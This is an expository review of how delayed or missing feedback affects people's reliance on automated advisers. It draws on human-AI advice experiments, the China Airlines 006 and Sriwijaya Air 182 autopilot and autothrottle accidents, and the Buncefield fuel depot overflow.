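*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studies how people change their decisions when two AI advisers contribute to one result. Each participant plays a naval battle game, commanding five aircraft for up to seven minutes. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommends how many aircraft to send to defend the player's carrier, and another recommends how many to send to attack the enemy's. The player then has 30 seconds to decide. A single final score can therefore reflect as many as 14 recommendations.

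The analysis covered 26 players, who each played six games. Players who sent their defending aircraft late and gradually scored highest, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once, as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of the attack had a smaller effect on the score.

Players who kept the same style of defence often switched from an early attack to a late one after a game with a displayed score of zero, but did so much less often after a good game. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players associated losing with too little defence, and so held back aircraft they would otherwise have sent to attack. After heavy losses, players also shifted towards more cautious strategies overall, although the best defence involved more risk than the one the adviser recommended. These changes seemed sensible but did not address the main reason for the poor scores.

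The experiment is a plausible example of failed credit assignment, but it cannot show that delay was the cause, because no comparison group saw outcomes immediately. The delay was also only partial. Both sides' scores were on the screen throughout, so players could see that the game was going badly, but not which decision was responsible.

Parakh and Feigh judged decisions against the best defence they could identify from players' scores, but did not prove that it was the best possible. Players who departed from the advice changed the course of the game, so their later recommendations differed from those given to players who followed it. The researchers asked players after each game how much they trusted each adviser, but did not analyse the answers. They instead inferred whom players blamed from how they played next, though a player might delay an attack for another reason, such as to keep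 aircraft in reserve.

### What prompt feedback does and does not teach

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) compared people who received prompt feedback with people who received none. Eighty students acted as quality inspectors, using the length of bars in a picture to sort products into faulty and sound. A warning system marked each picture red or green. The system was right 90% of the time for half the students and 70% of the time for the others. Within each half, some students learned after every decision whether they had been right.

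The researchers measured sensitivity (d′), which is how well a person or system tells faulty products from sound ones. The last column of the table shows the share of answers that someone with that sensitivity would get right if they favoured neither answer.

| Who decided | Sensitivity (d′) | Approximate share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 1.79 | 81% |
| Better system alone | 2.60 | 90% |
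| Students with better system, feedback | 2.48 | 89% |
| Students with better system, no feedback | 2.00 | 84% |
| Poorer system alone | 1.05 | 70% |
| Students with poorer system, feedback | 1.61 | 79% |
| Students with poorer system, no feedback | 1.60 | 79% |

With feedback, students using the better system performed almost as well as the system itself. Without feedback, they did not do significantly better than students working alone. Students with the poorer system should have ignored it, but even after 200 rounds of feedback they still used it to some extent and did worse than they had alone. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people feel they should both make some use of an aid and contribute something themselves. Students were also told when they were wrong, but not whether they would have done better alone. The system's mark appeared one second after the picture, so they often could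 not know what they would have decided without it.

Feedback increased reliance but did not change how much students said they trusted the system. All the students had already received feedback during 80 training rounds with the system, so the experiment tested what happens when feedback stops. A supervisor who trains on old cases with known outcomes and then moves to live ones is in a similar position.

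Each system's reliability stayed the same in that experiment, but Holland and Neyedli (2025) changed it as people worked in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*. Eighty participants judged whether images with a 51 to 49 split of orange and blue pixels contained more orange or more blue. For half of them, the automated assistant began at 50% accuracy and improved by ten percentage points every 50 trials until it was always right. For the others, it began at 100% and declined to 50%. Everyone saw the true answer after every trial and rated their trust every ten trials.

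Participants' trust did not change with the assistant's accuracy. Those who began with the perfect assistant trusted it more throughout, even when it had become no better than chance. Their accuracy fell with the assistant's, which suggests that they kept relying on it. They may have had little else to go on because the image was so difficult, but that does not explain why their stated trust stayed level.

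An earlier experiment at Holland and Neyedli's university gave participants no performance feedback. A blog post about it, *Most people don't trust automation*, suggests that people who start with a faulty system soon stop considering its advice and then cannot tell that it is improving. Holland and Neyedli expected feedback to solve this problem, but it did not. They had no group without feedback, so their conclusion that feedback made trust more stable depends on comparing separate experiments.

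### Reacting too much to one result

Feedback can also make people react too strongly. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, ran two experiments with 1,511 people in total, again on speed dating. Participants estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date, and revised the estimate after seeing an AI's prediction. Some then learned what the couple had decided before moving on to the next one.

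The researchers measured what they call behavioural trust, which is reliance in the terms used here, by the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − initial estimate).

Suppose a participant first says 40% and the AI says 80%. A final answer of 60% gives a weight of 0.5, and 80% gives a weight of 1. A participant who overshoots the advice and ends at 90% has a weight of 1.25, and one who moves away from it to 30% has a weight of −0.25.

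Outcome feedback increased the average weight participants gave the AI's advice in both experiments. The AI was more accurate than most participants' first estimates, so relying on it more should have helped them considerably, but their accuracy improved only slightly, and the improvement was statistically significant in only one experiment. Feedback also made responses more extreme in both directions, which the average does not show. The share of answers that overshot the advice rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%.

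The researchers then ran an exploratory analysis of how one result affected the next decision, to explain why accuracy had improved so little. When participants had moved towards the AI's estimate and it turned out to be worse than their own, they gave its advice less weight on the next couple, and their errors grew. This happened only in the groups with feedback.

A single error is weak evidence against a good adviser. Ahn and colleagues' model was about 79% accurate, and an adviser that accurate has about a 90% chance of making at least one error in ten decisions. Someone who relies less on the adviser after each error will repeatedly pass up advice better than their own judgement. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), a study of 75 people doing a memory task with an automated aid, failures also changed trust more than successes did. A supervisor who receives errors in late batches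 might overreact less to each one or overreact to the whole batch.

Feedback reduced reliance on average in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, the opposite of its effect in Ahn and colleagues'. For example, among participants whose predictions had rarely matched the model's, those without feedback agreed with it on 76% of later cases, and those with feedback on 66%. Both changes in reliance could have been improvements. Ahn and colleagues' model was better than most participants, while Fogliato and colleagues had filled two-thirds of the feedback phase with cases on which their two models disagreed, so one of the models was wrong in each of those cases.

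People can also adjust their trust in the right direction but not far enough. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool's success rate had stayed the same, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 after five. Bids fell by 6 cents, compared with 20 in this simple calculation, though participants also had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so.

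Judging by the same bids, if a tool failed five times in ten but users saw only one of those failures, they would presumably bid about 27 cents for it, even though it deserves the lower price.

### Where feedback works better

*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes several ways feedback can fail. It may leave a person's stated belief unchanged, change it too little, or change the belief but not the person's reliance on the adviser. Each failure needs a different remedy. More evidence may not help someone whose belief has stopped changing, and someone whose belief is already correct may need help acting on it.

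In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants managed missions for uncrewed vehicles by accepting or rejecting automated advice. When their trust was inappropriate, some received a message to take their time and check the display carefully. These messages did not improve how accurately they used the advice, but making the automation more transparent did. The messages did not identify what the advice had got wrong, so they differed from feedback on outcomes. More transparency does not always help. Ahn and colleagues gave some participants charts showing which facts had driven the AI's predictions, and the charts had no reliable effect on reliance or accuracy.

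*Learning to Trust* (2026) reports the most encouraging results. Its participants learned to interpret an AI's statements of confidence. The experiment measured calibration by comparing how often the AI was right with how often participants believed it at each of 11 confidence levels. Calibration improved with practice, even when the confidence signals were inverted. By the late trials in the inverted condition, participants had partly reversed how they read the signals, and they believed about 73% of the AI's correct answers and 35% of its wrong ones.

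A confidence signal gives people a cue on every trial that is consistently related to whether the answer is right, even if the relationship is inverted. Holland and Neyedli's assistant gave no such cue when it became less reliable. The difference fits Kahneman and Klein's view that people need both valid cues and feedback to develop good judgement. It also suggests that delayed feedback could keep supervisors from learning to use a confidence signal, because they cannot discover that the scale is inverted until someone reports which answers were right.

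### A late error is not a late report

Some experiments vary when an automated adviser makes its errors, rather than when people learn of them. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports two experiments on a serious error by a predictive algorithm. An error made when people had just started using the algorithm reduced their reliance on it substantially and for a long time, while an error made after extended use caused a smaller, temporary reduction. When people had more control over how they used the predictions, the timing of the error had no significant effect.

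In these experiments, the late error occurred late in the sequence of decisions. With delayed feedback, an error may occur early but be reported late. Suppose an adviser makes an error on its third decision. A supervisor who gets prompt feedback learns of it while still forming a first impression, but one whose feedback is delayed by 60 days learns of it after thousands of apparently good decisions.

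If people treat late reports of errors as they treat errors that occur late, the delay would weaken their response as well as postpone it. But there is also reason to expect a late report to provoke a stronger response. An error seen immediately on the thousandth decision leaves the first 999 looking as good as before, whereas a late report of an error on the third decision shows that the record was incomplete, and a sensible supervisor would ask how many other apparent successes were also errors. *When Algorithms Err* cannot show which reaction is more common.

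Searches of PubMed, preprint servers and the wider web found no experiment that varies how soon people relying on an automated adviser learn of its errors. Such experiments are scarce, if any exist. The available ones compare feedback with no feedback, or feedback on individual results with feedback on a total, while Parakh and Feigh made every player wait for feedback. The category-learning experiment by Maddox and colleagues did vary the delay, but only up to ten seconds and without an adviser.

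A direct test could give all participants the same adviser, making the same errors on the same decisions, and vary whether they learn each outcome immediately, 20 decisions later or 100 decisions later. It should measure trust and reliance separately, because Wiczorek and Meyer found that one can change without the other. It should also separate the effect of delay from the effect of receiving fewer reports. In a session of 120 decisions, participants with a 100-decision delay would learn only the first 20 outcomes, while those with immediate feedback would learn all 120. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to continue until both groups had received the same number of reports, or withhold some reports from the group with immediate feedback.

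## Aircraft: autopilots and autothrottles that hide a growing fault

Pilots can get late feedback even when every instrument is working. An autopilot can mask a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault exceeds what the autopilot can correct. Masked faults led to accidents on a Boeing 747 in 1985 and a Boeing 737 in 2021. The automation hid the growing imbalance for less than three minutes on each flight, but mechanics had already tried to fix related problems on both aircraft, and their ground tests had found nothing wrong.

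### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles with 274 people on board. It had been flying for nearly ten hours, almost entirely on autopilot. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) uses the flight recorder to reconstruct what happened next.

Turbulence made the airspeed fluctuate, and the system that managed thrust reduced power on all four engines and then increased it again. Three engines responded, but the fourth, the outer engine on the right wing, stayed at low thrust and flamed out about a minute and a half later. The aircraft now had more thrust on the left than on the right, which tended to turn and roll it to the right.

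Pilots are trained to counter this mainly with the rudder, but the autopilot could not move the rudder. It used only the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft, and this turned the pilots' control wheels to the left, up to a limit of about 23°.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank | Airspeed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:11:10 | Centred | Level | 251 | Three engines accelerate and the fourth does not |
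| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left | 250 | The wheel steadies |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left | 243 | The fourth engine has flamed out |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left | 3° left | – | The autopilot reaches its limit |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° left | Level | – | The aircraft is rolling slowly to the right |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right | 225 | The captain has just released the altitude hold |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right | 221 | The captain disconnects the autopilot |

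The flight engineer saw that the engine's gauges did not respond and told the captain, and everyone could see the airspeed falling, but the crew did not know how much correction the autopilot was applying. For almost three minutes the attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level, showed level wings or a slight left bank. The heading changed by only about 4°. Only the control wheel showed the growing imbalance, but the captain did not include it in his regular scan and did not have his hands on it. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control".

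The masking ended at about 10:13:58. For the next 52 seconds, the attitude indicator showed a steadily steepening bank to the right, but the captain was looking at the airspeed indicator next to it. He tried to regain speed by using the autopilot to lower the nose. When that failed, he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster by hand.

Disconnecting the autopilot also removed its correction to the left. The wheel returned to the centre within about four seconds. It then moved as far as 59° to the right, which made the roll worse, and then 57° to the left. The captain had not used the rudder. The aircraft rolled onto its back, pitched almost 70° nose-down and entered cloud. Both pilots thought their attitude indicators had failed, but the NTSB found that the pilots were disoriented. They regained control after coming out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet, and landed in San Francisco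 with large parts of the tail missing and two people seriously hurt.

### Norman's argument for more feedback

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman used this accident to argue that the problem was inadequate feedback, not "overautomation" as critics of automation had claimed. He made the argument in *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989), which the Royal Society published the following year.

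Norman asked readers to imagine one captain who hands control to an autopilot and another who hands it to a first officer flying by hand. The first officer would probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", while the autopilot would make the same corrections silently. Norman's explanation was that an autopilot can work without reporting its corrections, so a designer can meet the specification without providing any report.

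Norman also described a crew whose aircraft was leaking fuel from one wing at 35,000 feet. The autopilot compensated for the imbalance by turning the control wheel, and nobody noticed. The second officer then mentioned an odd reading on a fuel gauge, and the captain saw that the wheel was off centre. By the time they had found the leak, the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. Norman later took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a NASA simulator. The second officer missed the wheel again, even though he had read the original report. Pilots can in principle detect the imbalance from the wheel's position, but they can easily overlook it.

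A simple alert could have given the China Airlines crew more time to respond. The control wheel turned from 7° to 20° between about 10:12:40 and 10:13:10. A warning set at 15° would have sounded at least 100 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot, and half a minute before the autopilot reached its limit.

Norman counted this accident among those in which the crew was unaware of the developing problem, and wrote that they had too little time to find its cause once the autopilot could no longer cope. The NTSB's evidence is less favourable to the crew, who knew about the engine more than three minutes before they lost control. The same engine had lost thrust on two flights earlier that week without causing an upset, so the fault was survivable with this aircraft's automation.

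Norman's comparison also depends on a human colleague speaking up and the captain taking notice, and one of his own cases gives reason to doubt that this would happen. In a 1979 crash that involved no automation, a first officer failed to realise during the approach that his captain had become incapacitated, partly because the captain rarely answered him anyway. When United Airlines had captains feign subtle incapacitation in a simulator, other crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem. Norman reasonably took the 1979 crash as evidence that missing feedback is dangerous with or without automation, but it also means that replacing an autopilot with a person does not guarantee feedback.

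Fatigue is another possible explanation. The upset occurred at 2:14 a.m. in Taipei, four to five hours after the captain's usual bedtime, and he had slept for only about two hours during the flight. The NTSB accepted that fatigue could have impaired him but concluded that the evidence did not show that it had, because he was alert to the engine problem as it developed. This reasoning is not entirely convincing, because a tired person can be alert to one problem and slow to look at anything else. The captain behaved this way, although the recorder data cannot show whether fatigue was the reason.

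The evidence on procedures is much stronger. Boeing's training manual told pilots who lost an engine while on autopilot to add thrust, trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred, then disconnect the autopilot and finish trimming by hand. The captain had practised engine failures on 11 simulator flights during his initial 747 training. If he had followed the procedure, he would have looked at the wheel, discovered the imbalance and removed most of it. He also had the engineer try to restart the engine at 41,000 feet, although a restart was unlikely to work above 30,000 feet.

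The procedure gave pilots the feedback that the displays did not, but only if they remembered to use it. Masking explains how the autopilot could reach its limit without anyone reacting, but not the last 52 seconds, when the attitude indicator was correct and the captain was not looking at it. The NTSB named his preoccupation with the engine fault and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and overreliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

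Norman did not think a complete solution was available. He said any competent programmer could write a warning for excessive wheel deflection, but nobody knew how to build a system that would recognise and explain the next unforeseen problem. Adding a separate alarm for every possible fault would also cause problems, because crews already had too many unreliable alarms.

### Sriwijaya Air Flight 182

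On 9 January 2021, a Sriwijaya Air 737-500 crashed into the sea less than five minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 62 people on board. Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, published its final report in November 2022. AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021, lost height* (2022) reproduces much of the investigators' analysis.

The aircraft was climbing with the autopilot and autothrottle engaged. An autothrottle controls engine power by moving the thrust levers, one for each engine. When the crew selected a gentler climb, the engines needed less thrust, so the autothrottle began to pull both levers back. Friction or binding somewhere in the right lever's mechanical linkage kept it from moving, so the autothrottle pulled the left lever back further to compensate.

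A safety feature may have helped to hide this fault. Pilots need to be able to override the autothrottle by holding a lever, so a switch in the linkage disengages the drive to that lever when the drive meets strong resistance. Enough friction in the cable also triggers the switch.

The airspeed settled at about 238 knots and the climb at about 2,000 feet per minute, probably close to what the crew had selected, so by those measures the automation was working. But the right engine stayed at climb power, with its lever at about 46° throughout, while the left engine slowed. The uneven thrust pushed the aircraft to the left during what should have been a right turn, and the autopilot countered by turning the control wheel to the right. Times in the table are in Coordinated Universal Time.

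| Time | Left lever | Bank | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:38:40 | 47.5° | 20° right | The left lever starts to move back |
| 07:39:19 | 35° | 15° right | The levers are 11° apart |
| 07:39:40 | About 22° | 15° right | The autothrottle should have disengaged |
| 07:39:48 | 17.6° | Level | The right turn has stopped |
| 07:40:03 | 9.3° | 37° left | A bank angle warning sounds |
| 07:40:05 | – | – | The captain disconnects the autopilot |
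| 07:40:10 | Idle | – | The autothrottle disengages |

When the warning sounded, the captain disconnected the autopilot and turned the wheel to the left for four seconds, which steepened the left bank to about 49°. The investigators thought he may have believed the aircraft was banking too far to the right, because he would have felt the wheel turned that way. He then turned the wheel to the right, but too late to recover. As on the China Airlines flight, disconnecting the autopilot removed the correction that had been limiting the roll, and the pilot's first input made the roll worse.

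The 737's cruise thrust split monitor was intended to prevent this. It disengages the autothrottle when the engines' thrust differs and the autopilot needs large movements of the spoilers, panels on the wings, to control the roll (KNKT, quoted in the aviation blog Satcom Guru, 2022). The monitor required a spoiler reading of at least 2.5°. Boeing calculated that the spoiler had reached 3.7° by 07:39:40, while the aircraft was still banked to the right. Disengaging the autothrottle then would have stopped the left lever from moving any further, but the autothrottle disengaged 30 seconds later, when the lever had already reached idle.

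The investigators thought the monitor had probably received a spoiler reading that was too low, but could not establish why. A sensor, actuator or linkage might have been damaged or badly adjusted. If a reading was invalid, the monitor's logic treated the spoiler as having moved far enough, but it had no protection against a plausible reading that was wrong. The autothrottle masked the stuck lever, and a dormant fault in the monitor allowed it to keep doing so.

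### What the pilots could have noticed

The investigators concluded that the crew had had time to see the problem. The levers were visibly apart, the engine gauges disagreed, and the attitude display showed the bank changing. The aircraft rolled out of its right turn and into a left bank during a 17-second gap between two of the first officer's routine callouts, and pilots who flew the scenario in a simulator recognised that the aircraft was off course. They suggested that "automation complacency" might have reduced the crew's monitoring, and that confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out information that fits an existing belief, might have added to the effect, since the crew expected a right turn and the wheel was turned to the right.

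The wheel's position was therefore more misleading here than on the China Airlines flight. A wheel turned 20° to one side is odd in straight flight but looks reasonable during a turn, although it should return to near the centre once the turn is established. An alert that sounded when the thrust levers were 10° apart would have been easier to interpret and would have given the crew at least 44 seconds before the bank warning.

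The finding of complacency is less certain than the finding that nobody noticed. Investigators could not determine what the pilots were doing during the 17 seconds, so they had no measure of how often the crew checked the instruments. They inferred poor monitoring from the outcome, which is the circularity that Merritt and colleagues identified in definitions of complacency. Recorded data showed that this aircraft's levers had moved apart on seven earlier occasions, and none of those pilots had noticed until something else drew their attention. The simulator pilots did not notice the levers either until they looked at the engine gauges. When so many pilots miss a cue, much of the problem is how the cockpit presents it.

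The crew were also busy answering air traffic control, setting the altimeters and probably entering a new altitude. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes an experiment in which people found over 70% of engine faults when they did the checking themselves. When automation did the checking, they found far fewer if they also had two other tasks, but monitoring did not suffer if it was their only task.

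Long experience with reliable automation can have a similar effect. In a later essay, Norman wrote that people who supervise automation that nearly always works "would learn complacency". The captain had almost 18,000 flying hours, but he had also seen this fault before. On 15 March 2020 he was in command of the same aircraft when uneven thrust rolled it as far as 41° to the left and the autothrottle also disengaged late. He and his colleague recovered and completed the flight. For unknown reasons, they did not report the event to the airline or enter it in the maintenance log, so the people who could repair the aircraft received no feedback about it. The captain's own feedback had been prompt and alarming, but the investigators thought the experience might not have changed his view that the automation was reliable.

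### Repairs that passed the ground test

The mechanics got feedback more slowly, because they learned whether a repair had worked only if the fault came back in flight and a pilot reported it. Between 2013 and the accident, pilots reported 65 autothrottle problems on this aircraft and 61 differences between the two engines' readings. Six reports described the right lever as slow to move to idle during descent and two described it as hard to move, which pointed fairly directly to friction.

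In 48% of cases the mechanics cleaned electrical connectors. They also replaced several components and the whole right engine, but the problems continued. After the accident, investigators found no fault in the autothrottle parts the mechanics had removed. According to the log, nobody had examined the mechanical linkage between the cockpit levers and the switch that responds to resistance.

The ground test helps explain why. Mechanics ran the autothrottle computer's built-in test, and if it reported no faults they signed off the repair. The maintenance manual had a further, interactive test, which they did not go on to perform. The built-in test could pass while a cable was still sticking, so a pass was weak evidence that the aircraft was fixed. The last three weeks followed this pattern:

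- On 20 December 2020, the autothrottle problem entered the list of deferred repairs. Mechanics replaced the computer and closed the item on 30 December.
- On 3 January 2021, the autothrottle failed again. They cleaned the computer, and the test showed no fault.
- On 4 January, the problem returned. They cleaned a switch and closed the item the next day.
- On 7 January, recorded data showed uneven thrust again. The aircraft crashed on 9 January.

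The airline could keep flying the aircraft during this time because a 737 can depart without a working autothrottle, as TimesLIVE's *Faulty system, poor pilot monitoring contributed to Sriwijaya Air crash* (2022) explains. Pilots can control the thrust by hand. The rule is reasonable for an autothrottle that is switched off, but less so for one that works most of the time.

An intermittent fault also makes ineffective repairs look successful. The 65 reports cover about eight years, and the aircraft spent roughly nine months of that time on the ground, so on average it was in service for about 41 days between reports. If the reports came at random at that rate, a repair that did nothing would still be followed by ten days without a complaint about 78% of the time (e^(−10/41)). Reports were more frequent in the final weeks, but a mechanic judging a single repair might not have known that. The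 investigators thought the mechanics had probably not been told that the fault kept recurring. The airline's maintenance control centre reviewed deferred repairs daily and weekly and could have connected them, but it did not get the mechanics to look further.

China Airlines had the same difficulty over a few days. On 15 February 1985, the engine that later failed on Flight 006 lost thrust at 41,000 feet. Mechanics inspected it, drained a filter and found nothing wrong. It lost thrust again at 43,000 feet on 18 February. Mechanics replaced several parts and ran the engine on the ground, and the results were normal. It failed on the next day's flight. The NTSB found about four thousandths of an inch of wear in the fuel control, which slightly reduced the fuel supply during acceleration. A computer simulation showed that, under the conditions of the accident flight, this wear could keep the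 engine from accelerating when it also had to supply most of the cabin air. A routine ground run did not reproduce those conditions.

### Learning from flights that nobody reports

Airlines can shorten this loop by routinely analysing recorded flight data. Many aircraft carry a quick access recorder, which stores measurements that staff can download after ordinary flights. Software searches each flight for values outside set limits, such as an unusually steep bank. An analyst checks the results and passes any problem to the people responsible for training or maintenance. This can reveal events that pilots did not notice or report. Feedback is still delayed by the time needed to download, analyse and act on the data.

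Sriwijaya Air had such a programme, run by an outside maintenance company. An accident summary, *B735, en-route, north northwest of Jakarta Indonesia, 2021*, reports that pilots had entered none of the seven lever splits in the technical log. The recorder had captured all seven, but the airline analysed only a small proportion of its flights, and for three months nobody downloaded any data because of a shortage of staff and equipment.

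Analysing a sample of flights works better for finding common problems than rare ones. An airline that examined one flight in five at random would have about a 79% chance of finding at least one of seven flights with split levers, but only a 20% chance of finding the flight of 15 March 2020, which mattered most because it also revealed the late disengagement. The aircraft did not fly again until December, so anyone who had found the event would have had about nine months to investigate it on the ground.

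KNKT recommended that the airline retrieve more flight data and encourage staff to report hazards. However, data analysis would not have identified the whole fault, because the recorder did not store the spoiler positions. The data could reveal that the autothrottle had disengaged late, but not that the monitor had probably received a false reading.

### A safety device with hidden faults of its own

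Regulators had known for decades that 737 thrust levers could drift apart. *UPRT Preliminary Thoughts on Sriwijaya 182* (Schroeder, 2021) includes the 1992 accident to China Southern Flight 3943 among earlier cases. The presentation gives the personal views of a specialist at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA issued *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 737-300, -400, and -500 Series Airplanes* (2000) in response to reports of levers slowly separating and causing aircraft to bank. The directive required airlines to install a new autothrottle computer, which contained the thrust split monitor.

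The monitor was meant to end the masking, but it depended on other sensors whose failures could also be hidden. During the Sriwijaya investigation, Boeing found that a broken wire in the flap position system could disable the monitor without the computer detecting it. The FAA (2021) ordered inspections for this fault, although KNKT later judged that it was unlikely to have occurred on Flight 182. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2022) then required repeated tests for spoiler sensor failures, which, FlightGlobal reported, the monitor could not detect.

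Airlines had to carry out the first spoiler test within 250 flight hours and repeat it at least every 2,000 hours, or 250 days for an aircraft that flies eight hours a day. A sensor that failed at a random moment between tests would stay broken for about 125 days on average before anyone found out, unless the crew needed the monitor first. The tests limit how long the fault can stay dormant, but it can still last for many hundreds of flights.

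Indonesia also now requires all airline pilots to receive detailed training in recovering from unusual attitudes, according to AviationPros' *Faulty System Combined With Pilot Error Led To Boeing 737 Crash*. KNKT had found that the lack of national guidance on these recoveries may have weakened the airline's training. The new requirement should help pilots respond correctly once they discover that the aircraft is out of control, but it will not help them discover this sooner.

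In December 2024 the FAA went beyond testing and required changes to the wiring on certain 737-300s and 737-400s, along with the removal of a device that limits the force on the ailerons, the wing surfaces that control roll. The directive, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024), addressed a report that the spoilers might not move far enough to activate the monitor because of the tolerances allowed when mechanics adjust the flight controls. The protection could therefore be missing on an aircraft with no broken parts, and a test for a failed sensor would not reveal it.

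## Industrial automation: the Buncefield fuel depot explosion

The Buncefield depot in Hemel Hempstead, England, received petrol, diesel and aviation fuel by pipeline and stored them in large tanks. Early on Sunday 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed while its supervisors believed it was still filling safely, and the vapour exploded. As on the Sriwijaya aircraft, a masked fault hid the danger, and a dormant fault had disabled the device that should have detected it. The supervisors had hours to notice the problem, and there had been warnings at the depot for months.

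The main account of the causes is *Buncefield* (2011) by the Competent Authority (the Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency, which jointly regulate major industrial hazards in England and Wales). *Colour Quest Ltd & Ors v Total Downstream UK Plc & Ors* (2009), a High Court judgment on which company had to pay for the damage, adds a detailed timeline and evidence about working habits in the control room.

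### The night of the overflow

Tank 912 could hold 6,000 cubic metres. At 18:50 on Saturday, ten minutes before the night shift took over, it began to receive petrol from a pipeline whose flow another company controlled from Kingsbury, in Warwickshire. The delivery was 8,400 cubic metres, but the tank had room for only 4,971 below its "high" alarm, so the supervisors would have to switch the flow to another tank during the night. At about 550 cubic metres an hour, the petrol would reach the alarm level in roughly nine hours, shortly before 04:00.

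| Time | What happened | What reached the supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| About 03:05 | The gauge stuck at 12.188 metres, with the tank 96% full | A reading that no longer changed |
| 03:29 | The petrol passed the "high" alarm level, 12.630 metres | No alarm |
| 03:34 | It passed the "high-high" alarm level, 12.730 metres | No alarm |
| About 03:55 | It reached the safety switch, at 13.114 metres | No alarm and no shutdown |
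| 05:20 | By calculation, the tank was full | The same reading as at 03:05 |
| 05:38 | Security cameras recorded vapour near the tank | No report yet |
| 05:50 | A tanker driver reported a smell of petrol and a white mist | The first warning |
| 05:53 | Kingsbury began to raise the flow to about 900 cubic metres an hour | No notice of the change |
| 06:01 | The vapour exploded | – |

The time for the safety switch is estimated from how fast the petrol was rising. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, an independent body that supervised the official investigation, also put the start of the overflow at around 05:20. The Competent Authority later reported that petrol was spilling from the roof vents by 05:37.

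More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped. It broke into droplets as it fell down the side of the tank, which helped it evaporate, and the vapour spread well beyond the depot in the still air. The explosion injured 43 people, and the fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. Nobody died, largely because the neighbouring industrial estate was almost empty at that hour.

### One gauge behind every reading

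The control-room screen and the three alarms that should have warned of a full tank all relied on the same gauge. Supervisors could set the level for the first alarm, while the levels for the "high" and "high-high" alarms were fixed. Because the gauge had stuck below all three levels, none of the alarms could sound. The second and third alarms could help if a supervisor missed the first, but not if the gauge failed.

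The supervisors had no instrument showing whether this pipeline was running, or how fast, so they also had to infer both from the rate at which the gauge showed the tank filling. A stuck gauge therefore looked the same as a pipeline that had stopped. A steady level could also be normal if tankers were drawing petrol from a tank as fast as the pipeline filled it. In an earlier incident, in November 2003, a supervisor noticed that the reading for another tank was not moving and wrongly assumed that the pipeline operator had stopped the supply. Filling continued for another hour.

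The screen made even this ambiguous sign easy to miss. It could fully display only one tank at a time, so supervisors stacked the windows for several tanks. That night, the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back, behind four others. According to the evidence before the High Court, the supervisor responsible did not look at it until he heard about the overflow.

The tanker driver called two hours and 45 minutes after the gauge stuck. The feedback delay was much shorter, because it ends as soon as supervisors can learn of an error. The petrol was rising by almost 30 centimetres every 15 minutes, so anyone who had opened the window twice, 15 minutes apart, would have seen the same figure both times and had reason to telephone Kingsbury. The rest of the delay before the driver's call came from the design of the display and the way supervisors used it.

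Later versions of the gauging system could compare the level reading with data on the filling operation and sound an alarm if the reading unexpectedly stayed the same. The Competent Authority thought such an alarm might have alerted the supervisors in time. It would have met Bainbridge's demand that automatic systems monitor variables for unusual movements, because it would have depended on the reading's lack of movement rather than on the false level.

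### Filling by alarm

Supervisors at Buncefield often filled a tank until an alarm sounded and then switched to another. Gauging system records showed that more than 20% of fills set off the "high" alarm. Guidance from the American Petroleum Institute, which the High Court accepted as best practice, warns against using such alarms to control routine filling because they are meant to signal a potential emergency. Supervisors should instead plan each fill in advance and regularly compare the remaining space in the tank with the petrol still to come.

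Conditions at the depot made planning difficult. The amount of fuel passing through had quadrupled since the late 1960s, and much of the increase came when a neighbouring terminal closed in 2002. Storage space was often short, so supervisors had reason to use as much of each tank as possible. The pipeline's flow rate could also change without notice, so a tank could fill much sooner than a supervisor had calculated.

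Management gave the supervisors little help. The depot had no proper written procedure for filling tanks, and each of the eight supervisors used the alarms differently. Two work instructions mentioned overfilling, but only to say that a switch on the roof would prevent it. A manager who oversaw the control room, but could not operate the gauging system himself, told the High Court that filling to the alarm was acceptable because space was tight.

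Filling by alarm also gave supervisors prompt, reassuring feedback. They waited, the alarm sounded, they changed tanks, and nothing overflowed. But each success showed only that the method worked with a functioning gauge. A supervisor could fill tanks this way hundreds of times without learning what would happen if the gauge stuck just below the alarm level.

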